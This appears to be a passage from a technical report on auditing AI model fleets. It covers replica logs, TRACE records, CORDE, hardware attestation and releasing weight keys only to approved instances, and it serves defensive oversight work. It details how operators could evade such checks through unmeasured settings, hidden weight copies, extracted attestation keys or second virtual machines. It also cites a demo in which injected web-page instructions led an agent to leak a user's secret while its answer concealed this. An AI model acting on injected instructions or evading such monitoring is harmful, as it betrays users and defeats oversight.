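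A log can number only the records that reach it. If ninety of 10,000 replicas never report, the log runs from 1 to 9,910 without a gap. Each replica therefore has to be numbered in a step it cannot skip, before anything can go wrong. If the operator is merely careless, the orchestrator could reserve a number when it orders each replica. Then if a debugging file switched off both logging and the classifier on ninety replicas, their reserved numbers would have no start records, and the auditor would know which replicas to ask about. An operator trying to conceal replicas would start them outside the orchestrator, so the number would have to come from something that the replica needs and the operator doesn't control, such as the key to the model's weights.

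Regular signals narrow the remaining gaps. If each replica sends a numbered signal every ten seconds, one that runs for ten minutes sends about sixty, and a break in the numbering shows when recording stopped. The signals also show more precisely when a crashed replica stopped. In the example fleet, ninety missing stop times left about 33 machine-hours uncertain, and a signal every ten seconds would reduce that to a total of about 15 minutes.

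Machines can send signals too, including when they are idle. If each of the 1,200 machines reports once a minute either the ID of its replica or that it is running nothing, that makes about 1.7 million signals a day, perhaps 350 megabytes. An operator who wants to hide a replica on a spare machine then has to sign ten false reports of idleness rather than just stay silent, and power meter readings could contradict those reports.

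### A false entry with a perfect proof

Suppose the operator records the classifier as on in all ninety replicas. The hash chain is intact, the inclusion proofs reach the root, the witness has signed, and the serial numbers run from 1 to 10,000. These checks pass even if the record is false, because none of them compares an entry with what happened in the replica.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues acknowledge that a transparent log cannot stop a dishonest party from submitting false statements, though it lets others hold that party to them later. If a witness locks in an operator's records within a minute, the operator has to decide whether to lie before it knows what will come to light. If an engineer later reveals the lie, the signed entry shows that the operator's system made the false claim at the time, so the operator can't blame a later clerical error. It may still blame a software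 fault, and the log alone cannot settle whether that is true.

Even an accurate log entry can prove less than a reader assumes. Microsoft warns that the audit log in one of its tools for controlling agents records attempts, not outcomes. Khare, writing about an experimental recorder called AgentTrace, notes that a trace of an action does not prove the action was allowed. Similarly, "classifier on" in a start record means that the server read that setting, but the classifier could have crashed a minute later. The request counts in the stop record would probably reveal the crash, if the replica ran long enough to send them.

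### Logs from the instance, the orchestrator and the cloud provider

| Who writes the log | What it can cover | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | Weights, settings, requests, the classifier's decisions | Everything after a crash or while logging is off | Anyone who controls the image or settings |
| The orchestrator | ID, machine, image, start and stop | What happened inside, and instances started by other means | The operator's administrators |
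| The cloud provider | Machine, region, hours, overall hardware use | The model, safeguards and callers | The provider's staff |

The instance's own log is the most informative, but it is the easiest for the operator to falsify. Only that log would show that the classifier was off, while the provider would see 15 ordinary machine-hours.

Short-lived credentials make it clearer which instance wrote an entry. Under SPIFFE, a widely used standard, a running program receives a temporary certificate after a check of some of its properties. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that this can distinguish thousands of instances of one configuration, but it authenticates the container and not its content. A replica with the debugging file could therefore get a valid certificate.

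It would be sensible for each instance to record its own description, the orchestrator to assign the numbers, and the cloud provider to act as a witness by signing roots without reading any records. The provider would then learn little about the customer. This works less well when the provider and the operator are the same company.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers, who would identify their customers, keep high-level records of how much computing each one used, and in some cases report to the government. They compared this to how airlines must keep passenger records and banks must keep records to combat money laundering. The proposal built on US Executive Order 14110, which called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. They wanted to extend record keeping to domestic customers above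 a threshold of computing power.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for cloud companies in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. No country appears to have adopted the full scheme since.

### TRACE

The most prominent attempt at a common record format is TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August, and AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it (Linux Foundation, 2026). It is less clear who will do the technical work. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mention of the coalition.

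TRACE mostly combines existing standards into one signed record about an AI agent, according to the project's own description, *TRACE v0.1* (2026). EAT provides the record's outer format, SPIFFE identifies the running program, SLSA describes how the software was built, EAR carries the result of an outside verifier's check, and SCITT links the record to a public log. The processor's hardware backs the signature.

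The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* contains much of what an auditor needs: hashes of the weights, the policy and the tool calls, a measurement of the software, the policy's mode, the number of tool calls, and the time of issue. It has no field for the machine, the region, the caller, or when the instance started and stopped. Its subject is a service name ending in "payments-processor/prod", which every replica of that service could share, so an auditor would need something more to count replicas, such as a separate signing key for each instance.

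The sample also shows that a correctly formatted record can contain a wrong date. Its issue time, a Unix timestamp, falls in June 2025, but the log address in the same record is dated June 2026. This is surely a mistake in the example, but a signature over the wrong date would still verify.

Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, is more careful about scope than the publicity around TRACE. Siddique, who works for OPAQUE, describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and produces the records. The records cover which tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call and which policy was loaded. They do not yet cover what happens inside the tool's server, and they cannot show that the policy was the right one. So they would not reveal a missing classifier on ordinary requests and answers unless the operator had made that classifier part of the policy.

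Some of the design was unfinished when Siddique wrote in July. Work to link each record to a public log was still under way, although the sample record already includes a log address. *TRACE v0.1* lists Nvidia's H100 as a supported platform, but Siddique lists confidential GPUs as future work. By default, the program issues one signed record at the end of each session. A short-lived instance that crashed mid-session might leave no record, so an operator of an auto-scaled fleet should probably choose the option to issue one per call.

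### Recording before anything leaves

Shiina and colleagues go further than TRACE, because their system, CORDE, makes the log entry a condition of acting. It protects the users of a confidential AI service, where hardware isolation keeps prompts hidden from the company that runs the service. An agent in such a service still has to send some information out, for example to a search engine. CORDE allows this only in a fixed order:

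1. The agent's software prepares a declaration with the user, the exact data, the recipient and the reason.
2. A separate log service, also isolated by hardware, stores the declaration and confirms it.
3. Only then does the software send the data, and only to the declared recipient.

Nothing is sent out unless the confirmation arrives. In a demonstration, hidden instructions on a web page caused an agent to send a user's secret to an outside address. The agent's final answer mentioned only a café's opening hours, but the declaration contained the secret and its destination.

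In a service with many instances, an instance could write to one log while the user reads another, even if all the software involved is approved. CORDE therefore gives each log its own public key, and the user checks that the instance is bound to the key of the log they are reading. The log service also holds the key to stored conversations and releases it only to approved instances bound to that log, so a new instance that picks up the conversation while the user is offline has to use the same log.

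Declarations add little delay. On a benchmark of 723 agent tasks, with about 18.5 outside calls per task, each declaration took 43 milliseconds and the average task took 0.44% longer. All 13,402 calls that reached the outside servers matched a declaration. The log service's throughput levelled off at about 880 entries a second. Shiina and colleagues describe their tests as evidence, not as a formal security proof.

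CORDE records disclosures of user data, not whether a classifier ran, but an auditor could use the same order of events. The log would hold the key to the model's weights and release it only after storing a replica's start record. This would take 43 milliseconds per replica, a barely noticeable delay even if 150 replicas started at once. The operator then couldn't start any of the ninety replicas without a record, unless it had an unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere.

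CORDE doesn't transfer perfectly to audits, because Shiina and colleagues assume a provider that avoids any misconduct its users could notice. An operator under audit may be bolder. If enough of the log's machines crash at once, CORDE loses its keys and nobody can retrieve the old records in verified form. Users and auditors may be unable to tell whether such a loss was deliberate, so an operator with something to hide could destroy the whole log and call it a crash. Keeping copies with the auditor would remove the incentive to do this, as would a rule that counts lost records as violations. A provider could also declare data in a scrambled form that only it can read, which would leave the log intact and complete but useless to its intended reader.

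### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Instance records cost almost nothing to store. At one kilobyte each, the example fleet's 10,000 records come to 10 megabytes a day. Request records take far more space. If each replica handles four requests at a time and each request takes ten seconds, the fleet serves about 425 a second, or 37 million a day. Keeping ten kilobytes of text for each would take about 134 terabytes a year, which still fits on six large hard disks before backups. To avoid sending every request to the shared log, each replica can build a small Merkle tree of its own requests and log only the root when it stops, or every few minutes if it might crash.

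Privacy is a more serious objection, because a log of callers and conversations is a target for thieves and governments. Replacing a customer's name with its hash offers little protection, since anyone with the customer list can hash every name and look for a match. Hashing the name with a secret random value prevents this, and the operator reveals that value only for the records the auditor draws. The 448-byte proof for one record reveals nothing readable about the other 9,999.

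Entries in an append-only log can't be removed, so operators usually accommodate a user's right to have personal data deleted by keeping the data outside the log and recording only a hash of it combined with a random value. Deleting the data and the random value makes the hash meaningless but leaves the log's hash tree intact. The auditor loses that evidence, so the rules should set how long the operator must wait before deleting it.

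Operators also worry about what competitors could learn from a log. Its growth shows how many replicas start and when, which roughly indicates demand, and a new weights hash could reveal an unannounced model. Random values hide the hashes, and the operator can hide the rate of starts by adding the same number of entries every minute, some of them blank. The auditor would then have to include the blank entries in the sample to check that they really are blank.

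These measures let an auditor confirm that records are intact while reading very few of them. Testing whether the records are true is more intrusive, because an outsider or a program that both sides trust will have to read the real settings of some replicas, and perhaps real conversations.

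## Attestation of what an instance is running

Log entries are hard to trust when the operator's own software writes them. With attestation, the processor produces part of the record. It hashes the software that starts on it and signs the hash with a key that the operator should not be able to access. An auditor can then check what an instance loaded without reading the operator's conversations.

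Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can attest to it. For AI models, the most useful kind is a confidential virtual machine, where the TEE contains a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

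### One attestation from start to finish

When a burst replica runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, its attestation depends on a secret key that the manufacturer put into the chip at the factory. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that this key certifies the attestation keys that sign reports, and that a chain of certificates links those attestation keys to the manufacturer's root key. Without that chain, a signature would show only that somebody's key had signed the report.

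As the replica starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before running it. In an example from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel. The kernel could do the same for the model server. The hash has to come first because a program that is already running could give a false account of itself. The hardware keeps the results in a register that software can add to but not rewrite:

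new value = H(old value, H(next component))

This works like the hash chain in a log. The final value, called a measurement, changes if any component changes or loads in a different order.

The auditor sends a fresh random number, which the processor includes in its signed report so that the operator cannot reuse an old report. This proves that the processor signed the report after the auditor's request, but it doesn't show when the software was measured. For example, a report signed at 14:09 may still describe what the replica loaded at 14:00.

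Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, list what such a report contains. Their draft, written by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, covers confidential virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. These fields matter most to an auditor:

| Field | What it holds | Use for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | A hash of the virtual machine's initial contents | To identify the software it started with |
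| Four runtime registers | Measurements added after launch | To identify software, settings or weights loaded later |
| Owner's configuration | A value that identifies the settings for this workload | To identify the safeguards, if the operator uses the field for them |
| Custom data, 64 bytes | A random number, a public key or a hash | To show that the report is fresh and which key belongs to the instance |
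| Debug flag | Whether the host can read the private memory | To reject instances that are open to inspection by the host |
| Platform ID | A number for the physical machine | To match the report with the inventory |

A checking service, which the auditor may run, verifies the certificates, the signature and the random number. It also checks that the chip's firmware has no known flaws, because a flaw discovered later can make a report from older firmware worthless. Then it compares the measurements with a list of approved values. An operator with two approved images would have two acceptable launch measurements.

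The service signs its verdict, and the operator can keep it after the replica shuts down, so an auditor can read it a month later. But the verdict alone doesn't stop a bad replica. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warns that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a log that nobody checks. To stop a bad replica, the service has to grant or withhold something the replica needs, depending on the verdict.

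### Attesting the processor and the AI chip together

A large model does most of its computing on GPUs, which have their own memory and firmware, so the auditor needs to check them as well as the main processor. Otherwise, the operator could connect the processor to a GPU whose memory the host can read. Checking only the GPU isn't enough either, because the auditor wouldn't know what software sends it work. Intel (2026) published a sample GPU attestation result that includes the firmware and driver versions and shows that debugging is off, but it contains no information about the model or its safeguards.

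According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Nvidia's GPU protection requires a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The GPU and the virtual machine exchange keys and encrypt the data passing between them. In Intel's procedure for checking both chips together, software in the virtual machine collects a report from the processor and another from the GPU. Intel's service checks the processor's report and sends the GPU's report to Nvidia, which compares it with its list of approved measurements. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for a machine in the example fleet.

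The two reports also have to be tied together, or an operator could pair a good processor report with one from an approved GPU in another machine. Using the same random number in both does not prevent this, because the operator can send that number to any GPU. The approved software in the virtual machine has to check the GPU it will use, and it also has to hold the keys to the encrypted connection.

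Kostal and colleagues' format has a field that records whether all the parts are provably tied together, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, so an auditor should reject a result that omits it or sets it to "unknown". The draft also assumes that the hardware stays the same after the check. Adding a GPU to a running machine would invalidate the result, and the system must block such additions.

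The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data directly with each other, but the GPUs in a replica that splits one large model across eight chips normally do this constantly. An auditor of the example fleet would probably need a format that also covers the connections between GPUs.

### Releasing the key to the weights

The most useful thing to withhold from an unapproved replica is the model itself. The operator stores the weights encrypted, and a key service gives the decryption key only to instances that pass attestation. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes such a design for Kubernetes, which wraps each pod in a small confidential virtual machine. Combined with the temporary key in Kostal and colleagues' draft, the exchange would run as follows:

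1. The replica starts with the weights still encrypted and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. It asks the key service for the key to the weights, and the service sends a fresh random number.
3. The replica returns the joint report, which covers that number and its temporary public key.
4. The service checks the report against the approved values.
5. If everything matches, the service records the release and encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key, so that only this replica can read it.

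Each record could include the measurements, the machine and the time. The key service writes these records, so switching off a replica's own logging would not prevent them.

This also prevents one declared replica from passing the key to ninety hidden ones, as it could with an ordinary key service. A replica running approved software can't share the key unless that software has a function for doing so.

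### Does every replica then comply?

If this system works, the auditor no longer has to search for hidden replicas. The argument is short:

1. No replica can serve the model without readable weights.
2. The weights can be read only with a key from the key service.
3. The service gives that key only to instances with approved measurements.
4. An instance with approved measurements follows the rule until it ends.

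It follows that every replica of the model complied, including any the auditor does not know about. No method based on logs or sampling can support a claim of "only" so directly. But the argument depends on several premises, and an operator can make some of them false without tampering with the hardware.

The operator must have no unencrypted copy of the weights. This is much harder to guarantee in an audit than in the situation Nvidia designed for, where a model's owner wants to hide it from the company that runs the machines. In an audit, the operator often owns the model, so it probably had unencrypted weights during training, testing and quantization, and copies may survive in backups. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. If anyone can download the model, the requirement cannot be met.

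A search of an operator's storage could find a readable copy of the weights carelessly left on a test server, but an operator determined to hide a copy can keep it where no auditor will look. The operator could then run the ninety replicas on spare machines without requesting keys from the key service. Training the model inside TEEs and encrypting the weights before they leave would prevent this for future models, if the auditor could confirm that both steps were taken.

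Someone other than the operator must also control the key service and its list of approved values. Otherwise the operator could approve the debugging settings for ten minutes or send itself the key. The auditor could run the service, or the operator could run it in a separate TEE. Birkholz and colleagues describe how a party that relies on a checking service can first require the service to attest itself.

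The approved hashes must belong to software that follows the rule. A hash identifies software but doesn't show that it behaves properly, so someone has to review the code and confirm that the classifier screens every request. They also need to know that the software with that hash was built from the reviewed code. Gloria Z recommends builds that anyone can repeat to get an identical file, but notes that these are still uncommon. Every update needs a new approved hash, and the service must stop accepting old ones when someone discovers a flaw.

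The software must not change after it is measured. Someone who exploits a flaw in the kernel could replace a program or a settings file, and the report would still show the original measurement. To make this harder, designers leave out tools that could alter a running system, such as remote login and software installers. A server that can load adapters on demand must also restrict which ones it loads. The approved software could accept only adapters from an approved list and record each one in a runtime register before loading it.

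The attestation key must also stay secret. Anyone who extracts it from a chip can sign a report with any measurements they like, for software that never ran on that chip.

### A classifier switched off by an unmeasured setting

Suppose the operator of the example fleet has set up attestation and key release, but the measurements cover the image, the kernel and the weights, not the settings file. All 10,000 replicas then produce identical measurements, and the key service approves every replica, including the ninety that start without a classifier.

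The hardware worked correctly, and nobody copied the weights or changed the software. Matching the approved values did not show that an instance followed the rule, because it could match them with the classifier on or off. The auditor would have 90 signed verdicts for replicas that broke the rule, which might be worse than having none.

According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized incomplete measurements as a source of weaknesses in its audit of WhatsApp's confidential AI service. Settings can reach a program through environment variables, start-up arguments and feature flags, which operators use to turn functions on and off. The measurement has to include any of these that can disable a safeguard.

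One solution is to put the settings inside the measured image. Another is to measure a hash of the settings file and have a small program check the file against that hash before the model server starts. Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services, does something similar. Its measured start-up command fixes the configuration, and the first program to run enforces it and collects the GPU's attestation.

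With either fix, the ninety replicas would fail attestation and never receive the weights. A careless operator would see the failed starts and could correct the file within minutes. Until then, the mistake would reduce capacity but not cause a violation. An operator trying to cut corners would need approval for the second file, which an auditor would refuse.

A feature flag that changes at 14:05 needs different treatment, because it takes effect after the measurement. The approved software would have to ignore such flags or accept only values that keep the classifier on. It must also stop serving if the classifier crashes. If the classifier runs in its own instance, the replica has to verify that instance's attestation before sending it requests.

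### Apple's Private Cloud Compute and similar services

Several companies already use attestation for AI, mostly to convince users that nobody can read their requests. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple commits to giving its staff no privileged access to a running server, even during a serious outage, and to preventing anyone from expanding privileged access by loading extra software.

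Apple has promised that users' devices will check servers and send data only to those that attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024, *11th June 2024*). Unapproved servers would therefore receive no requests, whereas a key service would deny them the model weights. If the system works as described, an auditor could conclude, without a list of servers, that approved software received every request from these devices. The auditor could not rule out that Apple also ran the same model elsewhere for another purpose.

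Outsiders can check much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for listing software releases, checking that the public log of releases is consistent and downloading the matching programs. Researchers can also start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac and run the model there. In its 2024 announcement, Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log or once an update is available, whichever is sooner. A server could therefore run software for weeks before any outsider could examine it, although the log would already contain the software's hash.

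At first, Apple designed the chips, owned the machines and wrote the software. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) therefore concluded that attestation gave users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. Apple could have used those keys to sign false reports.

That changed somewhat in June 2026, when Apple announced that it would also run the service on Google's cloud, with Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), software attestation for any component that someone could exploit to leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in the fleet. To forge a report there, Apple would presumably need the other companies' help or a weakness in their hardware.

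Apple said it would publish all the programs for this version and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that the system was not complete when it was announced and that Apple planned to add the full protections gradually during testing.

Apple built these checks to protect privacy, so they don't show that a safety classifier ran. An operator could use the same mechanisms to prove that it follows a safety rule, but somebody would have to write that rule into the approved software and review it.

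### CACTEE: certificates for location and energy use

Some permitted conditions concern where an instance ran or how much energy it used, which cannot be determined from its software. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes certificates that record such facts while a computation runs. The system can certify properties of datasets, models and software without revealing the files.

A small program called the controller runs in a TEE on an Intel processor. It starts confidential virtual machines and attests them, and only it has administrator access to them. When the controller starts, it creates a key pair, and the processor includes a hash of the public key in the controller's attestation. The controller signs the result of each computation with the private key. Anyone can check that signature against the attestation, even after the controller and the virtual machines have shut down.

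To establish location, the controller records the region the service provider requested, the cloud provider's own data about the virtual machine, the location several databases give for its internet address, and the time messages take to reach known computers in many cities. The message times are the hardest to fake. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a genuine reply within one millisecond means the other computer is at most 150 kilometres away. A dishonest cloud provider could add delay by sending traffic through another country, but it could not make a genuine reply arrive sooner. It could also fake replies, and Akkus and Rimac suggest encrypting the requests to prevent this.

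The method estimates only the country and may get even that wrong near a border. The controller measures location when it sets up the virtual machine, so if the provider later moved the running machine abroad, the certificate would still give the old location. An auditor tracking a long-running replica's location would want repeated measurements.

The energy figures are weaker evidence because CACTEE estimates them from the vendors' software tools and the chips' specifications. A virtual machine in a rented cloud often can't read the hardware's power sensors. In one test, certifying a small language model's benchmark score took about 65 minutes and an estimated 119 watt-hours, and produced a 25-kilobyte certificate. Such an energy estimate may be good enough for a sustainability report, but an auditor looking for hidden work would still need a physical meter.

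CACTEE would also need changes before it could certify a replica that serves users. It runs each computation on fixed inputs, without network access, and signs the outputs at the end, but a chatbot keeps receiving inputs while it runs. The controller could perhaps sign a record every few minutes, though Akkus and Rimac have not tested that.

### A second virtual machine on the same hardware

Gloria Z wrote the assessment quoted above during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does not necessarily share its views. The assessment is broadly optimistic about using TEEs to monitor AI. An operator could build access checks, safety classifiers and logging into the approved software, and an auditor could verify that software without seeing anyone's conversations. Companies already sell confidential AI services, so they also have a commercial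 reason to fix many of the problems.

However, the assessment points out that attesting one virtual machine is not the same as monitoring the whole physical machine. The software that manages virtual machines could start a second one beside the approved one, with a different model or no monitoring. The approved virtual machine could not detect the second, because the hardware isolates them. According to its release notes, Nvidia has added support for several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU, so running more than one is an ordinary use of the hardware.

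Key release stops the second virtual machine from reading the protected weights, but that machine can still run any other model. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. At the same speed per GPU, the idle 11.5% of the example fleet would reach it in about ten days.

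This gap matters less than a leaked copy of the weights if a rule covers only one named model. If the rule covers everything an operator runs, the auditor still needs compute accounting, for which Gloria Z sees no settled design. One option would be to require every chip to attest to approved software at all times, even when idle. The auditor would then need a complete list of chips and a way to notice when one stopped reporting.

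### When the operator owns the machine

Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated the protections in current processors. Chip makers have generally responded that the protections are not meant to stop such attacks, and that customers should rely on the data centre's physical security. This is reasonable for a company that rents machines, because designers mainly wanted to keep out administrators and other software, and locked cages and cameras deter the occasional dishonest employee.

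An audit reverses those roles. An operator that owns the machines also owns the cages and employs the people who watch the cameras. It can open a server, attach equipment to the memory and work on an attack for months without anyone noticing. Birkholz and colleagues note more generally that people may trust a device on their own premises but not the same device in somebody else's hands.

Extracting the attestation key from just one of the 1,200 machines could be enough to defeat the whole scheme. The operator could use it to forge a report with approved measurements, obtain the key to the weights and decrypt them. It would then have a readable copy and could run as many unapproved replicas as its hardware allows. The key service would have recorded one release that looked like all the others. Checking the machine's ID against an inventory would not help, because the machine is on the list.

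Physically tampering with the machines is much harder if the operator rents them from an independent cloud provider, because the operator would need the provider's help to open one. If the operator owns the machines, the auditor could seal them in tamper-proof enclosures or inspect them for signs of interference.

The risk also depends on the operator. A careless operator will not extract keys by accident, and one that cuts corners is unlikely to set up the hardware lab needed to extract them just to save some computing time. For both, attestation with fully measured settings is strong evidence of what they are running. An operator determined to hide its activity may consider extracting keys worth the effort, especially if it is a government or is backed by one.

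Such an operator may not even need to open a machine, because whoever can certify attestation keys at the chip maker can produce valid reports for machines that do not exist. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for an international treaty to rely only on chip makers based in one country, and calls this dependence on the makers' keys the biggest open question. If chip designs were published, outsiders could look for deliberate weaknesses, but they would still have to trust the factory that made the chips and whoever installed the keys.

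## Attesting instances that live for seconds

A server that runs for months can attest when it starts, and a ten-second delay at that point hardly matters. The example fleet, however, starts 9,000 burst replicas a day, and each one has to attest. For even shorter-lived instances, such as the sandboxes where agents run code, attestation can take longer than the job itself. Engineers therefore try to skip or reuse parts of it, which can weaken the evidence auditors get.

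### What each new instance costs

The delay comes from booting a confidential virtual machine, measuring its software, and producing and checking the signed report. Sabanic and colleagues found that a confidential virtual machine took 8.3 seconds to boot, compared with 3.7 seconds for an ordinary one. It is slower partly because the processor has to create a new encryption key and prepare encrypted memory. Measuring the confidential machine's kernel took up to 1.1 seconds.

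*EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds to attest an Intel confidential virtual machine together with an Nvidia H200. That test used a pre-production system with Intel's certificate service running on the same machine, so a distant service would probably take longer. Checking an existing attestation report can be much faster. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports that verification took under 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases in a test on Amazon's Nitro system.

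In the example fleet, the slower boot and the report would add about 5.8 seconds to each burst replica, or 1% of its ten-minute life. This comes to about 14 machine-hours a day. For a function that runs for one second, the same delay would be almost six times its running time.

Much of the boot time depends on the software inside the virtual machine. Ramaswamy and colleagues list a boot time of 6.8 seconds for a confidential virtual machine under Kata Containers, a tool that wraps containers in virtual machines, but a third of a second for a stripped-down version.

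### Hacher's reuse of measurements

Sabanic and colleagues built Hacher to avoid repeating this work. It starts one confidential virtual machine and runs many functions inside it, each in its own isolated process. A small program called the trusted monitor has the highest privileges and controls which memory each process can access. The ordinary operating system still handles network traffic and scheduling, but users do not have to trust it because it cannot read the functions' memory.

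The monitor keeps templates, known as zygotes, which are processes with a programming language and its libraries already loaded. A new function starts as a copy of a template and shares its memory. The monitor duplicates a page of memory only when the function tries to change it, a technique called copy-on-write. This gives three kinds of start:

- In a cold start, the monitor has to fetch the template, hash it and compare it with the approved value. This takes about 2.4 seconds once the virtual machine is running.
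- In a lukewarm start, the template is already in memory and the monitor copies it in about 10 milliseconds.
- In a warm start, an existing process takes another request.

The attestation follows the same pattern. The processor signs a report on the monitor, and the monitor saves the hashes of the template and the function. For each later call, the monitor hashes only the input and output and combines these hashes with the saved ones. On warm starts, this cuts measurement time to about 0.25 milliseconds. The saved hashes remain valid because the monitor makes the template's memory read-only after loading it.

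In Hacher, the monitor signs the combined report with a private key that the function's provider supplies, and users trust that provider. In an audit, the provider would be the operator, which could use its own copy of the key to sign false measurements. An auditor would need to change this one detail by having the monitor create the key itself and include the public half in the processor's report.

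Saved hashes could matter even more for AI models, because larger files take longer to hash. Hacher's prototype needed about 1.1 seconds to hash the monitor and a 60-megabyte template without using the processor's hashing instructions. At that speed, a 200-gigabyte model would take about an hour. Faster hashing would help, as would a Merkle tree that lets the replica check many pieces of the file at once.

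### A simulation with four million calls

Sabanic and colleagues also simulated a cluster of 100 servers, each able to run 32 functions at a time. They used the half-hour Azure sample mentioned earlier, though in this part of their paper they give its size as about 4.1 million calls instead of 3.8 million.

| System | Median delay before a function starts | 99th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machines | 489 seconds | 881 seconds |
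| Ordinary virtual machines | 1.3 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Hacher | 5 milliseconds | 1.5 seconds |

The median delay of 489 seconds is almost 60 times the boot time, so most of it must be queueing. A slot cannot take work while it is booting, so requests queue up. With 150 servers, the 99th-percentile delay for confidential virtual machines fell from 881 seconds to 50. The simulation therefore mostly shows what happens when slow starts overload a cluster of fixed size. An operator could avoid much of the delay by adding servers.

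### Reducio and confidential containers

Ramaswamy and colleagues built Reducio to address two practical drawbacks of Hacher. Hacher depends on an AMD feature that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels, and cloud providers would have to change their software to support it. Reducio puts its monitor inside the virtual machine's kernel and needs no such changes. The kernel must declare each step of copying a process, and the monitor blocks any step that would expose protected memory. Copying a 196-megabyte program took about 10 milliseconds, much the same as in Hacher.

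The other drawback is memory use. Templates for just 21 test functions filled about 5 gigabytes, and a real platform might need tens of thousands of templates. Reducio predicts which functions users will call soon and keeps full templates only for those. For the others, it keeps a smaller template with just the language runtime, or a bare one with only basic system libraries. Compared with keeping a full template for every function, this used 64% less memory and raised the typical delay from 322 to 384 milliseconds. The slowest requests were delayed much more, with the 99th-percentile delay rising from 2.7 to 8.4 seconds.

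Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that functions run only on ordinary processors, and Sabanic and colleagues tested Hacher only on ordinary processors. Neither system is ready to start a large model on a GPU, but both could suit the sandboxes that AI agents use.

Operators who run models under Kubernetes can use Confidential Containers, the open-source software behind the key-release design described earlier. Each pod then has to boot and attest its own virtual machine. According to Nvidia, the pod also downloads and unpacks its image inside the encrypted memory, where the host cannot see it. This takes time but helps the auditor. If replicas on the same machine can no longer share a downloaded image, the example fleet's image store would record about 9,000 downloads for its burst replicas, close to the number of starts, instead of 200.

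### When the delay matters for a model

Model replicas take so long to start that attestation usually adds little to the total. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured startup times of 57 to 85 seconds for six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Loading the weights took 5 to 11% of that time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, loading took 6.9 of 74.3 seconds, while compiling the model took 24.4.

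Loading the weights can become the main problem when a larger model runs on a confidential GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), loading a 120-billion-parameter model into an Nvidia B300 took 287 seconds with the default software, nearly half the life of a ten-minute replica. The GPU computes at almost full speed in confidential mode, but all data from the virtual machine must cross an encrypted link. Each transfer has a fixed delay, and transfers from the same program context must wait for one another. Yin and Wang cut the loading time to 8.4 seconds by preparing eight contexts in advance and sending data through them in parallel. These times come from single runs by employees of Phala, a confidential-computing company, but a second type of GPU gave nearly the same results.

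Other engineers are reducing the rest of the start-up time. Kim and colleagues cut whole cold starts to between 11 and 21 seconds by letting servers share start-up work. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model between GPUs in the same rack in 0.32 seconds, while standard loaders took 45 to 117 seconds to load them. The table compares the 1.16-second attestation with each of these times. The rows come from different hardware, and some cover only part of a start.

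| What happens at start-up | Time | Attestation relative to that time |
|---|---|---|
| Full cold start, 7-billion-parameter model | 74.3 seconds | 1.6% |
| Fastest cold start with shared work | 11 seconds | 11% |
| Loading 120 billion parameters into a confidential GPU, default | 287 seconds | 0.4% |
| The same, with contexts prepared in advance | 8.4 seconds | 14% |
| Copying 1.6 trillion parameters from a nearby GPU | 0.32 seconds | 3.6 times as long |
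| Copying a function from a template | 0.01 seconds | More than 100 times as long |

The delay added by attestation is a weak reason to leave a model replica unattested today, but it will become a stronger one as start-up gets faster. Copying weights from a neighbouring replica also creates a gap in the evidence. The new replica receives readable weights without contacting the key service, so the service neither checks nor records it. To close this gap, the sending replica would have to verify the receiver's attestation before allowing the copy. Zhu and colleagues did not test their system in confidential mode.

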